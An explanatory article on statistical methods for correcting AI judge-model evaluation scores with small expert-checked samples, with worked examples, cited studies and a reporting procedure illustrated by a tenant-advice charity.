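A judge model can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but collecting more of its verdicts doesn't remove its bias. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) covers 23 pairs of AI systems in which people clearly preferred one system. Two judges, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reliably matched people's choice on 22 of the pairs after 25 verdicts. Another judge, Luna, didn't reliably match it on 16 of the pairs at any sample size tested.

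An evaluator can use the judge to mark most of the answers and have experts mark a small random set, the checked sample, to see how far off the judge is.

### Correcting the judge's average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimate:

corrected score = judge's average over all answers + average of (expert's mark − judge's mark) on the checked sample

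Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's 10,000 answers, and experts mark 200 of them chosen at random:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 136 | 20 | 156 (78%) |
| Judge fails | 4 | 40 | 44 (22%) |
| Total | 140 (70%) | 60 (30%) | 200 |

The judge was too lenient on 20 answers and too harsh on 4, so its pass rate on the sample was 8 points too high. The corrected score is 80 − 8 = 72%. This is 2 points above the experts' 70% because the judge passed a smaller share of answers in the sample than overall, which suggests the sample was slightly worse than average.

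The standard error is

√(variance of the differences ÷ number checked + variance of the judge's marks ÷ number judged)

The differences are −1 on 20 answers, +1 on 4 and 0 on the rest, so their variance is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The standard error of the corrected estimate is √(0.1136/200 + 0.16/10,000), or 2.4 points. With the expert marks alone, it would be √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 points. Reaching 2.4 points with expert marks alone would take about 360 of them, 1.8 times the 200 used here.

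The method makes no assumption about why the judge makes mistakes, but the checked sample must be random. If experts mark only the answers that users complained about, the 8-point difference may not apply to the rest. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the difference estimator.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the correction on machine translations that people had already scored. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but intervals based on one judge model's scores alone contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on human scores alone.

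The correction is still worth making when a judge has high agreement with experts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which one biased judge had a high agreement score, 0.81 out of 1. Statistical tests on its raw verdicts still found a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time.

### How much the judge is worth

The same judge can be much less useful for a stronger model. Suppose experts pass 90% of another model's answers, and the judge again disagrees with them on 24 of 200, wrongly passing 12 and wrongly failing 12. The standard error is 2.1 points using the expert marks alone but 2.5 points for the corrected score, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

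*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

corrected score = experts' average + λ × (judge's average over all answers − judge's average on the checked sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's marks. The best weight depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts'. With that weight and unlimited marks from the judge, n expert marks give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) expert marks would give alone.

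| | First model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' pass rate | 70% | 90% |
| Judge's agreement with experts | 88% | 88% |
| ρ² | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Best weight for the judge | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Value of each expert mark, original correction | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Value of each expert mark, best weight | 1.95 | 1.12 |

Agreement is 88% in both columns, but the judge is far more useful in the first. Experts pass nearly all of the stronger model's answers in the second column, so the judge has little variation to predict there, but it makes mistakes just as often. With the best weight, the first model's score is 71.5% instead of 72%.

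*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the judge reduces the number of expert marks needed by a fraction of about ρ², which is 50% for the first model and 11% for the stronger one. Arawjo recommends a judge with ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against one below 0.2. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 expert marks per system, because the correction can be unreliable with very few.

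Collecting more judge verdicts soon stops helping much. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) considers an evaluator who wants the precision of 200 expert marks and has a judge whose verdicts have a squared correlation (ρ²) of 0.7 with expert marks. With 2,000 judge verdicts, 65 expert marks are enough. Even unlimited verdicts would only reduce that to 60.

### The limit for the strongest models

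Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, the correction can't do better than doubling the expert data. The conditions are:

- Every mark is pass or fail, and experts mark a random sample.
- The judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are.
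- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be correct on average over many samples.

Under these conditions, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the correction can at most halve the number of expert marks needed for a given precision. Dorner and colleagues also proved that no unbiased method does better than the correction with the best weight, so switching to another unbiased formula would not overcome this limit.

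The limit applies to the stronger model in the table because the judge is right less often (88% of the time) than the model (90%). It doesn't apply to the first model, which is right only 70% of the time. Under a more general version of the result, the gain is at most twice the ratio of the model's error rate to the judge's. For the first model that is 2 × (30/12), or 5, but the actual gain is just under 2.

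Correcting a judge model's scores with a small checked sample matters most for the strongest models, because there may be no better model to judge them. Without correction, a judge that is no better than the models it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 70 right plus 10 more, and model B gets the same 70 right plus 20 more, so their true scores are 80 and 90. If the judge's answers are used as the answer key, A scores 90 and B scores 80, because a model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

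In experiments with 2024 models, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The gain was slightly higher when judges gave probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts, but still below two for models about as good as the judge. The limit is a mathematical result, so it applies to today's models whenever its conditions are met. The way around it is to find tasks where judging is much easier than answering. For example, checking whether a cited page supports a claim is usually easier than finding the page.

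### Choosing which answers experts check

Newer work relaxes the assumption that experts mark a simple random sample. An evaluator can sort the answers into bands by the judge's score and sample randomly within each band. In the worked example, the bands would be the 80% of answers that the judge passes and the 20% that it fails. Experts passed 136 of 156 in the first (87.2%) and 4 of 44 in the second (9.1%). The estimate is then

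0.80 × 87.2% + 0.20 × 9.1% = 71.6%

This is almost the same as the 71.5% from the weighted correction, because both methods use the same information.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on data that people had already marked in full. Sampling within ten bands reduced the squared error by about 7% to 38% on three sets of human preferences. For one system in a test of whether citations support answers, it reduced the squared error by 66%, which nearly tripled the precision. That is more than a factor of two, but it is consistent with Dorner and colleagues if judging the citations was easier than finding them. Adding the best correction to this sampling reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

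The simplest version gives each band expert marks in proportion to its size, and it is a good default. Taking more marks from bands where the judge seems unsure can increase the error. For one system, the judge was almost certain about a band of answers, but people accepted only 77% of them. Allocating marks by the judge's uncertainty cut that band from 25 marks to 5, and the squared error for the system rose by 72%.

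In some evaluations, earlier results determine what people mark next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to rankings built this way. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that with the ordinary method, the evaluator should fix the sample size in advance. Someone who keeps adding expert marks until one model is ahead will find false differences too often.

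To compare two models, experts should mark both models' answers to the same questions, so that hard questions affect both equally. Gao and colleagues estimated that, for one set of English-to-Russian translations, using different sentences for each system would more than double the variance of the corrected comparison.

### Borrowing a set of answers that experts have already marked

Sometimes nobody can mark a random sample, perhaps because no expert knows the answers. An evaluator can then measure the judge on similar questions with known answers, as the UQ researchers did by testing validators on exam questions. But the difference between judge and expert does not carry over from one model to another, even if the judge is equally reliable on both.

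In the worked example, the judge passes 97% of good answers (136 of 140) and fails 67% of bad ones (40 of 60). If those rates held for a model that is right 90% of the time, the judge would pass about 91% of its answers. Subtracting the 8-point correction from the worked example would give 83%, which is 7 points too low. This judge overrates models that are right less than 92% of the time and underrates those that are right more often, according to a formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

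A better method is to borrow the two rates:

accuracy = (judge's pass rate + share of bad answers failed − 1) ÷ (share of good answers passed + share of bad answers failed − 1)

For the original model, this gives (0.80 + 0.67 − 1) ÷ (0.97 + 0.67 − 1), or about 73%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Borrowed rates mislead when the new model's mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose a persuasive model is right 60% of the time, and the judge rejects only half of its wrong answers. The judge would pass about 78% of the model's answers, and the formula with the borrowed rates would give an accuracy of 70%.

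*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more serious case, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of a judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge was barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using a separate checked sample for each model put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

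Borrowed rates are therefore risky for comparing models. Even a small checked sample from each model would help show whether the judge treats them alike.

### Planting known errors

Planted errors can test judges as well as critics. For example, an evaluator can change a dose in a correct medical answer and check whether the judge detects the error. The test should also include unaltered correct answers, since a judge that marks every answer wrong would catch every planted error. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that the median 2026 judge reacted to 93% of answers in which researchers had planted a flaw.

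Natural errors can be harder to catch than planted ones, so using the judge's catch rate for planted errors can inflate the estimate of a model's accuracy. Suppose the judge in the worked example catches 93% of planted errors but only 67% of natural ones. An evaluator who used the first figure in the formula would estimate the model's accuracy at 81% instead of 73%. The evaluator can reduce this problem by planting the types of mistake that models make in practice, but this leaves out any types that nobody has noticed.

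Planting a known feature in answers is more reliable for testing whether a judge has a suspected bias. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built answers from true and false statements, then added authoritative-sounding padding to some of them. GPT-4o-mini preferred the padded answer in every pair with equal content. The researchers also proved that ordinary comparisons can't show whether a judge is responding to padding or to quality, because both explanations predict the same verdicts. Showing the judge the same content at two lengths helps separate the two, whereas collecting more ordinary comparisons doesn't.

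de Wynter (2025), in *Labelling Data with Unknown References*, proposes testing a judge without any marked answers. The judge has to produce an example similar to the one it is marking, and a program checks that both meet the same criteria. In theory, a judge that doesn't know how to mark the example has a 1 in 64 chance of getting through three rounds. The experiments used strings of zeros and ones with exact rules, however, and few criteria for good advice are exact enough for a program to check.

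When the judge's error rates are uncertain, it is better to report the model's accuracy as a range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a formula for calculating this range from bounds on the error rates. In its worked example, the evaluator is confident only that the judge fails 60% to 93% of bad answers and passes 95% to 100% of good ones. The formula puts the model's accuracy between 67% and 83%.

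### A reporting procedure

Both Fiedler and Arawjo provide checklists for reporting results from judge models. Combined with the earlier steps of an evaluation, they suggest this procedure:

1. **Kinds of question.** Sort a random sample of real requests by what would settle them, and give the share of each kind.
2. **Definition of correctness.** State what counts as a correct or acceptable answer for each kind, and who decides.
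3. **Coverage.** Give the share of real use that the scored questions represent.
4. **Checked sample.** State how many answers experts marked, how the evaluator chose them, who the experts were and how often they agreed. Name the judge's exact version and give its prompt and error rates. Nobody should use the checked answers to improve the judge, because it would then look more accurate than it is.
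5. **Estimates and bounds.** Give a corrected score with its margin of error where there is a checked sample, and only bounds where the evidence supports nothing more.
6. **Unscored share.** State how much of the model's use has no score, and why.

Imagine a charity that is testing a model that advises tenants. It takes a random sample of 20,000 requests and sorts them into four groups:

| Kind of request | Share | Standard and method | Result |
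|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as the notice period for a rent increase | 30% | Matches current law; lawyers mark 400 random answers | 88% correct, ± 3 points |
| Advice on a tenant's own case | 50% | A housing lawyer would send it unchanged; a judge marks all 10,000 answers and lawyers check 200 at random | 72% acceptable, ± 5 points |
| Forecasts, such as whether a court will side with the tenant | 10% | The outcome, which is not yet known | Unscored |
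| Personal dilemmas, such as whether to report a flatmate for subletting | 10% | No agreed standard | Unscored |

The second row uses the figures from the worked example. Coverage is 80%, and the scored groups contribute 0.3 × 88 + 0.5 × 72 = 62.4 percentage points to the overall score. The share of all answers that are acceptable is therefore between 62.4%, if none of the unscored answers are acceptable, and 82.4%, if all of them are. Allowing for sampling error widens this range to about 60% to 85%.

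The charity also asks the model the opposite of each forecasting question and finds contradictions in 12% of the pairs. This proves that the model makes mistakes on forecasts, but those mistakes may not be in its answers to the tenants' own questions, so the 12% figure doesn't narrow the range. The charity should report that figure separately.

A short public summary could read: "The model gave acceptable answers to 72% of requests for advice on a tenant's own case (margin of error 5 points). This figure comes from a judge model's scores, corrected using 200 answers marked by housing lawyers. The model answered 88% of factual questions correctly (margin of error 3 points). We did not score forecasts or personal dilemmas, which make up 20% of requests. Across all requests, between 60% and 85% of answers were acceptable."

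That range is wide mostly because of the unscored requests, so more checks by lawyers would do little to narrow it. The charity could instead follow up the court cases and score the forecasts, or agree on a standard for answers to personal dilemmas.
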